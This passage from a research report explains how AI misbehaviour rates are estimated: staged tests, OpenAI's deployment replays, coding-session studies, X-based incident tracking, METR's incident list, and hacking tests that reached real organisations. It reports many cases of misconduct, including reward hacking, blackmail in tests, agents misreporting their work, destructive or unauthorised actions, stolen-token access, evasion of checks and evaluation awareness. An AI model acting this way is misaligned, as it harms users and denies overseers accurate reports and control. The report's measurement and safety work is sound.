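Staged tests estimate q, usually for only a few situations. Suppose a model overrules its user in 37% of ethical conflicts like the one at the AI company, but only one job in 100,000 involves such a conflict. Those conflicts would add about four incidents per million jobs. If one job in ten offers an easy way to cheat, and the model cheats in 0.8% of those jobs, cheating would add 800 incidents per million jobs.

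The choice of scenario also affects q. Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures and adjusted their scenarios against particular models, so they warn against using the results to rank models. A low rate may only mean that they didn't find the version of a scenario in which that model would fail. In one scenario, about leaking confidential safety results, Claude Opus 4.5 sent nothing outside the company in 20 runs, but its rate was higher in earlier versions with a more active human go-between. With 20 runs per model, the rates are also imprecise. Opus 4.7's two interventions in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 30%.

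A test that doesn't state its rules partly measures how well a model guesses what the examiner wants. Searching the web for an answer, for example, is cheating in an exam but good practice in most offices. Estimates of cheating therefore vary. Kouremetis found that 37.1% of passes involved cheating when he gave no rule against it. Earlier audits he cites found it in 0.3% of one benchmark's logs and in 3.4% of successful runs. Some of that difference may come from how carefully each auditor looked.

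Finding a cheat in a long record is hard. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) reported on a Meta test in which models had to locate the cheating in 169 records of agents doing research. Each record contained 264 commands on average, and typically only one was the cheat. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed cheats and false alarms. Most of the others scored below 53.

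Efroni considers human inspection unreliable too. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* instead plants shortcuts in its tasks, and software can detect when an agent uses one. This makes the count of planted shortcuts used much more trustworthy, but an agent may still find one that nobody planted.

### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness also makes the results less certain, and better grading can't fix that. In the AI company scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in five, and each of the other models in at most two. These counts cover only what the models wrote, and Lynch and colleagues caution that a model can detect a test without mentioning it.

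In an older scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the chance to blackmail a user, and in normal runs it never did. When Anthropic researchers suppressed the internal activity that represented the model's awareness of being tested, the blackmail rate rose to about 7%. The earlier result of zero was therefore partly due to that awareness. Suppressing the activity may have had other effects too, so 7% isn't necessarily the rate in a real situation.

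Recognising a test could also make a model behave worse. A model that takes a scenario for a game has no reason to avoid harming the people in it, and the UK institute's flag hunts closely resemble games. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which interfered most in the AI company scenario, also suspected an evaluation most often. It misbehaved about as often in the runs where it voiced no suspicion, but 20 runs are too few to show whether suspicion affected its behaviour. Correcting for evaluation awareness could therefore raise or lower the estimated rate of misbehaviour, depending on the model and the test.

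### Why researchers stage these situations anyway

Critics often complain that such scenarios are contrived. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes replies from two Anthropic researchers who worked on the earlier blackmail study. Aengus Lynch agrees that the team closed off the model's other options until the harmful one was the best way to reach its goal, but he points out that the model could always have accepted being replaced. Evan Hubinger says the team made it very clear that the result came from stress-testing and did not represent normal use.

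The stronger defence is that nobody can safely study rare and severe behaviour in any other way. Waiting for it to happen in real use means letting the harm occur. Ordinary testing is safe but, by the rule of three, far too slow for very rare failures. Incident reports come too late. They also rarely state how much the systems were used, so Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, decline to calculate rates from them. They recommend accelerated testing, an established engineering method in which testers put a system under unusual stress to bring out rare failures sooner.

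The comparison with engineering supports the use of staged tests, but results from AI models are harder to extrapolate to ordinary use. An engineer who overheats a component until it breaks can often use known physics to estimate how long it would last at normal temperature. Nobody has an equivalent formula for converting a blackmail rate in a fictional office into a rate in real ones. Until someone does, these tests can show that a behaviour is possible and whether a change in training or instructions reduces it.

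The defence is also weaker for behaviour that isn't rare. If agents cheat in one run out of ten, developers can count the cases in records of everyday work without staging a test. Staged tests also aren't always safe, because agents have sometimes taken unauthorised actions on the real internet during tests, as Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

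Lynch and colleagues want researchers to agree on fixed versions of these scenarios that don't favour any one developer's models. That would make comparisons fairer. Estimating how often the situations arise would still require data from real use.

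## Replaying real conversations before release

OpenAI can test a new model before release by giving it messages that real users sent to an older one. Risky situations come up about as often as they do in real use, and nobody has to think of them beforehand.

### How deployment simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They pick a user's message at random from real conversations and delete everything after it, including the old model's reply. The new model then writes its own reply. Another language model, called the judge model, grades that reply using written instructions for recognising a particular kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave in that way after release.

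An automated audit also searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour the researchers weren't yet counting. After release, they run the same judge on the new model's real conversations and compare the misbehaviour rate with the rate from the replay, a check that staged tests don't allow.

The user's later messages responded to the old model, so the researchers simulate only one reply per conversation. In early experiments, simulating more turns didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts.

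Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. They covered four releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and only the "Thinking" versions, which reason in writing before they reply. They left out business accounts, the coding tool Codex, any conversation with an attached file, and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. These exclusions make the results more representative of casual chat than of work.

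The judge looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, which users may have asked for. The other nine were closer to misalignment in ordinary operation, and most involved dishonesty, such as the model claiming to have finished a task when it hadn't.

Replayed conversations also reduce evaluation awareness. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or real use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. It labelled at least 98.9% of records in every group of traditional tests as tests, but many of those records had obvious giveaways, such as exam-style questions.

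### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers measure error as the factor by which a forecast misses in either direction:

error = max(forecast / actual, actual / forecast).

If a behavior actually occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, forecasts of 5 and 20 are both off by a factor of 2. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger.

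Williams and colleagues compared deployment simulation with OpenAI's usual test, which consists of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Across the nine kinds of disallowed content that test covers, there were 13 cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in seven, about as many as guessing would.

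For GPT-5.4, the researchers also compared deployment simulation with a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would be exactly as common as it had been with GPT-5.2. Deployment simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average, and in only four of the nine categories closest to ordinary operation. The simple forecast did well because the two models behaved similarly in many respects, but it can never predict a change. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and deployment simulation did better in eight of those.

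Some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies, show how much the quality of the forecasts varied.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Presenting facts as true against its own reasoning | 268 | 127 | 322 |
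| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The first forecast would have been very useful because it predicted that false claims about tools would triple. The fourth would have led a developer to expect fabricated facts to become half as common, but they became more common.

The researchers registered a set of forecasts in March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. In April, after the release, they replaced it with forecasts from a more realistic simulation. Nobody on the team had looked at the real rates by then, so they couldn't have adjusted the new forecasts to fit.

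To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 redo its own conversations. Write r(5.4) for the model's actual rate, r(5.4→5.4) for its rate when it answers those conversations again in the simulation, and r(5.4→5.2) for its rate on GPT-5.2's conversations, which is the forecast. Then

r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)].

The first factor on the right measures the effect of people having had different conversations with the older model. The second measures how far the simulation differs from the real product, for example because a search tool responds differently. The second factor caused most of the largest errors, and without it the worst miss would have been about 2.5-fold. This is fairly good news for the method, because OpenAI can make its simulation more realistic but can't know in advance what users will ask.

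### Calculator hacking

The last row of the table describes what OpenAI calls calculator hacking. A user might ask for a sum, and the model would type it into its web browsing tool while behaving as though it had searched for information. The answer may well be right, so the user has little reason to notice. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking and reports in its summary that, in GPT-5.1, it had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study.

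Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers' automated audit found it when they later had GPT-5.1 answer conversations people had held with GPT-5. Those conversations didn't need to contain the behaviour, because ordinary requests were enough to trigger it. A tester writing scenarios by hand would have had to imagine this odd behaviour first.

But the researchers already knew about calculator hacking when the audit found it. It is also the only new kind of misalignment they know of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied, so they can judge the audit's sensitivity from only one case, and a fairly common one. An audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new. Williams and colleagues infer that no new kind of misalignment occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, assuming the audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times.

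Finding the behaviour also did not make its frequency easy to predict. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, the largest error for that model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, says that a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol showed no calculator hacking. OpenAI has improved the simulation since the GPT-5.4 forecast, so this result deserves more trust, but a count from real use would make it more convincing.

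### A version that outsiders can run

Private conversations are the best material for these simulations, and only the developer has them. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a public substitute called WildChat. Its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 in exchange for permission to publish their conversations.

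Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, took about 100,000 of these conversations and had five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, rewrite the final reply. A judge model based on GPT-5 graded the replies in 19 categories. The researchers then compared the results with rates in real use, which they estimated from roughly 200,000 or more private conversations per model.

For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the estimates were off by a factor of about three on average. Across all five models, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. Even with these errors, an outsider could tell common failures from rare ones, because the real rates ranged over four orders of magnitude. By the rule of three, a failure that never appears in 100,000 replayed conversations could still have a rate of up to 0.003%.

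WildChat was less useful for comparing models. In the three-model analysis by Williams and colleagues, it correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. It still elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, even though the conversations took place more than a year before the model existed.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning, so Sheahan and Carroll repeated the grading with the reasoning hidden from the judge. For the misalignment categories, the average error rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The exception was concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled, since a hidden doubt is hard to detect without seeing the reasoning where the model expressed it.

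Errors in six categories that the researchers connect with agents, including false claims about tools and about finished work, were on average about 37 times as large as those in the other categories. A few very large errors probably account for most of that difference, since 95% of all the estimates were within a factor of 11. An outsider still wouldn't know beforehand which estimates were bad.

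The conversations help explain this weakness. About two-thirds of the sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. The conversations date from 2023, when people weren't asking chatbots to spend hours repairing software.

### Why the results agree with Petri's

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. Each model answered 10,000 prompts, and GPT-5.4, which was given no list of what to look for, judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned. They compared the resulting ranking of the models with one from Petri, the Anthropic tool that Lynch and colleagues used to simulate workplaces.

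Petri tests a model in invented scenarios rather than replaying old chats. An auditor model creates a scenario and plays the people and tools in it over many turns, trying to get the target model to misbehave, and a judge model scores the transcript. Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026), the source of the Petri ranking, gives the example of a model that faces shutdown unless it harms people, a situation that WildChat users rarely create.

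Yet the two rankings were almost identical. They agreed on 53 of the 55 possible pairs among the 11 models that appeared in both, with a rank correlation of 0.973 (1 is perfect agreement). Some points in Leike's chart had no labels, so Sheahan and Carroll used release dates to infer which models they represented.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between the two methods, and don't know which is right. Models that behave well in everyday chats may also behave well when much more is at stake, in which case tests that are easy to run on ordinary conversations would provide some evidence about dangerous behaviour. Alternatively, Petri's overall scores may depend largely on common faults, such as making things up or complying too readily with requests. Both methods would then measure general quality, and their agreement would be little evidence about sabotage or deception.

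The second seems more likely, because it doesn't assume that short, mostly harmless chats reveal how a model acts when threatened with shutdown. Researchers could test it by comparing the WildChat ranking with Petri's scores for severe behaviour alone. Release dates may also explain some of the agreement. Leike reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all became more aligned during 2025, so any two tests that favour newer models would produce similar rankings. Close agreement between the two rankings for models released in the same month would be much stronger evidence.

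### The judge and the private data

In the comparison between companies, an OpenAI model graded other OpenAI models. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that it may have favoured them, since its policies and safety training are similar to theirs. Using o3 as the judge instead reversed only five of the 105 pairs of models, which shows that the ranking doesn't depend on one particular judge. But o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias, so a judge from another company would be a better check.

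A flawed judge can also make forecasts look more accurate than they are. Suppose a model fabricates facts in 100 of every 100,000 replies and the judge catches only 30 of those cases. The simulation will predict about 30 per 100,000, and the same judge will later find about 30 in real use. The forecast will look accurate even though the true rate is more than three times as high. The reported errors therefore measure only how well a simulation predicts the judge's later verdicts, whether or not those verdicts are right.

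Outsiders can't look for such mistakes in the private conversations, so they depend on OpenAI to publish its misses. Williams and colleagues published them in detail. OpenAI also included estimates of this kind in its safety reports for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but it later said it couldn't fairly check the GPT-5.5 estimates because it had changed the simulation too much. A developer that wants credit for its forecasts needs to keep the old version of the simulation running long enough to test them.

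Even perfect grading wouldn't help with very rare failures. OpenAI puts the practical limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages, and it still uses adversarial tests for rarer failures.

### Replaying the work of agents

Simulating agents is harder because their actions change things outside the conversation. If an unreleased model had access to live systems during a replay, it could delete real files or leak real data. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools by writing what each command would have returned.

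They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. To make the simulated tool responses realistic, they gave the simulator the record of the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They then showed a judge model a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

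Some evidence suggests that the resulting forecasts are useful. A simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severe unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI found increases of similar size when it monitored employees' real use. Severe actions are those that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

The replays predicted that severe misbehaviour would be less common in the next model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in 54,218 replayed coding tasks, the judge flagged severe misbehaviour 34 times for GPT-6 Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of the Astra cases, a user asked why some notifications arrived twice. The model took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking for permission.

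A difference of 34 to 73 is too large to be chance, but it may overstate the improvement. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol, though this can't exclude tasks in which a model suspected a test but didn't write it down.

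The judge also relied on the models' reasoning to recognise misbehaviour, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The judge may therefore have failed to flag some of Astra's misbehaviour. This is more of a worry for subtle misbehaviour, such as deliberately doing a poor job, than for openly destructive acts, which OpenAI's tests suggest a monitor can usually detect from the actions alone.

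These simulations also give only a limited view of long tasks. The new model takes over for the final turn, which may include many commands, but the original model has already made every earlier decision. If the new model tends to go wrong gradually, by misreading the task in the first hour and building on the mistake for the next five, replaying the last turn won't show it.

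## What is seen in deployed systems: session studies and incident reports

A complete record of a real session shows an agent's gradual mistakes as well as its sudden ones. Some programmers publish their sessions with coding agents alongside their code, so researchers outside the AI companies can read thousands of these sessions and count the failures. For most other uses, outsiders hear about a failure only if somebody reports it.

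### What 20,574 coding sessions contain

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, the online folders that hold a project's code and its history. The sessions run from September 2024 to April 2026. Of these, 14,789 came from chat histories that programmers had saved with the tool SpecStory, and 5,785 came from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions whose owners had agreed to share them.

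The researchers count an episode of misalignment when a programmer corrects the agent or objects to what it did. The programmer says what they wanted, so the researchers don't have to guess. But this definition leaves out failures that the programmer missed or fixed without comment.

GPT-5.4 did most of the reading. It read each session as a whole, because an objection in the eighth message may make sense only alongside an instruction in the third. For each episode, it wrote a record with numbered quotations as evidence. This first pass produced 29,896 records, many of them wrong. Sometimes the model flagged behaviour that the programmer had no complaint about, and sometimes it attributed a fault to the agent when that judgement depended on files missing from the log. In a second pass, the model checked each record against its quotations and kept 16,118 of them, or 54%.

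Two experts then reviewed 200 of the remaining records. Every quotation was genuine, and they judged 93% of the records to be real episodes. They also rated how completely the method had captured the episodes in 30 sessions, giving an average of 1.77 out of 2. The final count is therefore fairly reliable for the failures it covers. But almost half of the records from the first pass were removed, which is a reason to be wary of any unchecked tally by a language model.

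There were 78 episodes per 100 sessions, but this figure depends heavily on how an episode is defined. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of SWE-chat in which programmers pushed back in 41% of turns. Their own method finds only about five episodes per 100 messages in sessions of the same type.

### Seven forms of misalignment

Tang and colleagues sorted the episodes into seven forms. Some of the agents worked inside a code editor, where programmers tend to supervise them closely, and others ran from the command line, where programmers tend to hand over larger jobs. Each column adds up to more than 100% because an episode can take more than one form.

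| Form | Example | All episodes | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | Turned a minimal database change into a full migration | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the programmer wanted | Built endless scrolling instead of separate pages | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | Said that tests had passed when they hadn't | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
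| Wrote faulty code | Broke a feature that used to work | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | Blamed stored temporary files for an error in one source file | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Did more than the task required | Changed code when asked only to explain it | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Botched a command | Ran it on the wrong path | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

Broken constraints made up 38.3% of episodes, or about 30 per 100 sessions. These figures don't measure how likely an agent is to ignore a given instruction, because nobody counted the instructions that agents obeyed.

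Many of these violations were merely irritating, such as when agents kept asking for confirmation after programmers had told them not to. In more severe cases, agents ran destructive commands without permission, including changes to cloud systems that put users' data at risk. Tang and colleagues attribute 74% of broken constraints to the agent failing to follow an instruction it had clearly received. They attribute another 5% to the agent's usual habits, as when it added extra checks to a script that the programmer wanted kept minimal.

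Programmers were partly responsible for some of the other failures. In 44% of the episodes where an agent misunderstood the programmer, the request left out something important. Any reader would have had to guess what was missing, though a careful one might have asked first.

Editor sessions had more than twice as many episodes per message as command-line sessions (0.132 against 0.051). But command-line sessions are longer, so the gap per session is much smaller. The published shares imply about 85 episodes per 100 editor sessions and 68 per 100 command-line sessions. The per-message rate is more useful for deciding how closely to watch an agent, and the per-session rate for deciding whether to give it a whole job.

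### Why so little lasting damage

According to Tang and colleagues, 90.5% of the episodes only wasted the programmer's effort and reduced their trust. Another 8.4% did damage that was easy to reverse, such as breaking a build. Only 11 episodes (0.07%) did damage that was hard to reverse. In one, an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted work that the programmer hadn't yet saved to it. In another, an agent published a release without confirmation.

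Eleven cases in 20,574 sessions is about one in 1,900, which could add up to a lot of damage across millions of sessions. But this rate is uncertain. The language model's severity ratings matched an expert standard in only 64% of cases, and the two experts had initially agreed in only 71%. The category is so small that misclassifying one episode in 1,000 would be enough to more than double it.

The low damage also depends on people watching the agents. In 91.5% of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem after the programmer objected, and in 3.0% it corrected itself unprompted. Tang and colleagues conclude that programmers deal with the damage before it spreads, and they doubt that this will continue as people supervise agents less. The 91.5% is high partly because of how episodes were defined, since an agent that caught its own mistake before anyone complained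 would usually not have entered the data.

The figures for the command line support their concern. In command-line sessions, 7.8% of the episodes that damaged something affected systems outside the project, compared with 1.6% in editor sessions. The two groups also used different agents for different work, so the difference may not be due to the command line itself.

Failures also came in clusters. After a session with at least one episode, the next session in the same repository had a 51.9% chance of containing another, compared with 33.6% after a session with none. An agent may keep repeating an uncorrected mistake, or some projects may be harder than others. Because the sessions aren't independent, the data are less precise than 20,574 independent sessions would be.

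### Whether coding agents are improving

The rate of misalignment fell between February 2025 and April 2026, by about eight episodes per 1,000 messages each month on a fitted line, far more than chance would explain. Likely reasons include better models and the changing mix of sessions, since command-line sessions have fewer episodes per message and make up more of the later data.

Broken constraints and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of the remaining episodes, while the shares of faulty code and wrong diagnoses fell. The number of broken constraints may still have fallen. For example, if the total fell from 100 episodes to 50 and broken constraints fell from 35 to 20, their share would rise from 35% to 40%.

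The evidence is stronger for the rise in the share of broken constraints, which was statistically significant in both editor and command-line sessions. The increase for inaccurate reports was significant only when the researchers combined the two kinds of session. They attribute both increases to training that rewards working code, which a program can check, more than it rewards obedience and honesty. This explanation fits the evidence from staged tests on reward hacking, but session records alone can't establish what caused the change.

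The programmers in these sessions chose to publish their work, and Tang and colleagues warn that they are probably early adopters. Private company projects are largely missing. A rate from this sample therefore describes a particular group of programmers and may not hold for others.

### Claims that nobody challenged

An August 2026 analysis of 8,600 coding sessions addresses one gap in this approach because it doesn't rely on a programmer objecting. Claude Opus 5 compared what each agent told its user with the evidence in the session, such as test output. It looked for overselling, which means giving the user a better picture of the work than the evidence supports. The analysts called a case severe if the overselling was blatant or had serious consequences. GPT-5.6 Sol argued against every severe verdict before they accepted it.

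Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of sessions. In one, a programmer started a planning process in which the agent was supposed to interview them about their product. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned an empty answer 16 times. The agent wrote down a decision for each question anyway and saved the list as a record of the programmer's choices. The programmer found out only because they wondered where the answers had come from.

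At that rate, a programmer who runs five sessions a day would encounter a severe case about once every 11 working days. Tang and colleagues' data contain roughly ten times as many inaccurate reports, about 18 per 100 sessions, but those include trivial ones. The two results aren't fully independent, because both draw on SWE-chat. The 1.8% rate is lower than most laboratory cheating rates, as one would expect, because it counts only severe cases and the work wasn't designed to tempt the agent.

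The same analysis found severe evasion of checks on the agent's work in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions, and one user accounted for almost half of the cases. A rate from session records can therefore reflect a few people's working habits as much as the agents' behavior. The analysts also warn against using their results to rank models, because people give different models different jobs.

### Incidents posted on X

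Outside coding, public session records are scarce, and researchers depend more on incidents that users report. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs the Loss of Control Observatory with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. The observatory searches the social network X for screenshots and shared chats in which an AI system seems to work against its user.

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, describe its first five months, from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. They define "scheming" as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They also collect "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be misaligned but not covert, or covert but not misaligned. They narrowed the posts down in stages.

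| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search terms | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a quick, cheap language model flagged as possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at least 5 out of 9 for evidence of scheming-related behaviour | 895 |
| Separate incidents, after merging posts about the same event | 698 |

The researchers collected nearly 3.4 million posts, of which 183,420 passed the first screening. The paper's abstract calls these 183,420 "transcripts", and the law firm Trowers & Hamlins gives the size of the original pool as over 180,000 transcripts. "Posts flagged for a closer look" would be more accurate, because the screening model had instructions to let borderline posts through and not every post contained a transcript.

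Dividing 698 by either number doesn't give a rate of scheming, because the search selected posts that mentioned AI along with a word for deception or a strong reaction. The sample therefore consists of complaints and alarm, and it includes almost none of the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

The count also depends on the cut-off. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the lowest passing score, which allows for partial evidence or minor behaviour. A cut-off of 6 would have left 182. The scoring seems reasonable, because on 52 test posts Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the experts' consensus slightly more closely than the two experts agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement).

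No incident scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that incident, an agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used free software package, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which didn't call for anything like this.

Cases like that are good evidence that a behaviour occurs outside the laboratory, but weaker evidence that the agents were scheming. In one of the more damaging cases, a coding tool was asked to clear a cache, a store of temporary files, and wiped a user's whole drive, including years of photographs. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that poor understanding may explain such losses better than a hidden goal. They told the scoring model to assume an ordinary error when in doubt, but screenshots often leave out the agent's instructions, which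 would help tell an error from scheming.

### Why counts of incidents don't give rates

An incident count combines three quantities. Let N be the number of times people use AI systems, p the chance that a use goes wrong, and s the share of failures that somebody notices, posts publicly and describes well enough to pass the screening. Then, on average,

recorded incidents = N × p × s.

Researchers who study sessions know N, the number of sessions in their sample. They also read every session, so s, the share of failures that get recorded, is close to 1 for failures visible in the record. They can therefore get p, the failure rate, by dividing the number of failures by N. The observatory knows only the product of N, p and s. If it records 300 incidents in a month, people may have posted one in ten of 3,000 failures, or one in 10,000 of three million.

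Shaffer Shane and colleagues say they lack the denominator needed to calculate a failure rate. They believe the true number of failures is almost certainly higher than their count, because many users don't recognise odd behaviour or don't post it, and many programmers can't share their employers' work. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that software developers posted most of the cases from 2026. In one exception, an Australian gym member's agent removed someone else from the waiting list for a popular class to get him the place, without telling him.

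A trend in the count has the same problem, because N, p and s can all change. Recorded incidents rose from 65 in the first month of the study to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. If people used agents three times as much and became 1.6 times as likely to post a convincing example, the count would have risen by about that factor even if the rate of misbehavior had stayed the same.

To allow for growing interest in the subject, the researchers also tracked the posts that passed the first screening, which rose by a factor of 1.7. Posts that combined AI with any negative reaction rose by a factor of 1.3. Credible incidents increased about three times as fast as general talk about scheming, so growing interest is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

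Growing use is a better explanation for the rise in incidents. During those five months, companies released several new models for agents, and OpenClaw, free software for running a personal agent, came out in November 2025. A person who moves from a chatbot to an agent gives it many more chances to delete or send something by mistake, and such mistakes make more striking screenshots. Tang and colleagues' data cover most of the same months and show a falling rate per message. The two results are compatible, because much more use can produce more incidents even at a lower rate.

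The observatory later recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, and 1,664 for the year so far, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) also reports that the July figure was almost double June's.

July's count is less striking beside the earlier data. The observatory had already counted 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March, almost exactly the same daily rate as in July. If the 2026 total of 1,664 incidents runs to the end of July, the first five months averaged 240 each, so June was unusually low and makes the rise in July look larger. July may still be the record for a calendar month. These figures are compatible with a fairly level count since February, though changes in the observatory's methods could also affect the comparison.

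Eastern Eye adds that most incidents in 2026 did no significant harm, but a growing share involved more serious deception or misalignment. Growing use alone is a harder way to explain a rising share than a rising number of incidents. The rise could still reflect reporting habits, since users who have seen many minor cases may post only the striking ones.

Other collections give very different totals because they use different sources. The AI Incident Database, which relies largely on news reports, added 148 incidents of all kinds from May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The observatory recorded 464 in June and July alone. Journalists rarely write about an agent that deleted somebody's test files, so a database built on news misses most of what programmers complain about on X.

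The choice of denominator can reverse a trend. The OECD, whose incident monitor also draws on news, notes that AI incidents are getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Neither trend shows whether the systems have become safer, because the amount of news about AI doesn't measure how much people use it.

### METR's collection of agent incidents

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is more selective. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention, and excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Eighteen cases come from METR's own capability tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that reported them anonymously. METR believes that most of the 24 public cases happened in real use.

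Each case has two scores, one for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and one for deception (what it did to avoid being found out). The scores depend on how much oversight would have been needed to stop or catch the agent. METR found elements of both in 25 cases, and in five the agent took steps that might have fooled a user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

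That last finding is only partly reassuring, because the list can include only incidents that somebody caught. If an agent had successfully erased the evidence, the incident would not be listed. METR warns that companies may have missed or kept quiet about much more severe incidents.

The list depends heavily on what developers disclose. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's safety reports and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic probably accounts for more cases because it described more incidents in enough detail for METR to use, not because its models misbehave more often. The 18 cases from METR's own tests aren't representative either, because METR chose the ones it considered most interesting from more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating.

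A catalogue like this is more useful for studying what can go wrong than how often it does. For example, someone designing a monitor can check whether the monitor would have caught each of the 44 cases.

### Tests that reached real systems

In the best-known incidents of 2026, models being tested for hacking skill broke into the computers of real organisations that had no part in the tests. This wasn't everyday use, and the models had been told to attack something, but nobody had asked them to attack outsiders.

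Anthropic disclosed three such incidents on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. In August it found a fourth, from January 2026. Its September assessment covers all four incidents, which involved seven runs and four models: Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and an unreleased research model.

All the exercises came from Irregular, a company that builds security tests for Anthropic. They were flag hunts like the UK institute's, set in a fictional scenario. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. TechSpot reports that a misunderstanding between the two companies caused the error. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against cyber misuse that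 Anthropic builds into its released products.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. The models had written that the systems they attacked were simulated, and the company accepted those statements. By September it had withdrawn this explanation and said that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude had written.

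Anthropic changed its mind after rerunning parts of the sessions with altered evidence. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. Other copies of the model, shown the same computer output without the rest of the session, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

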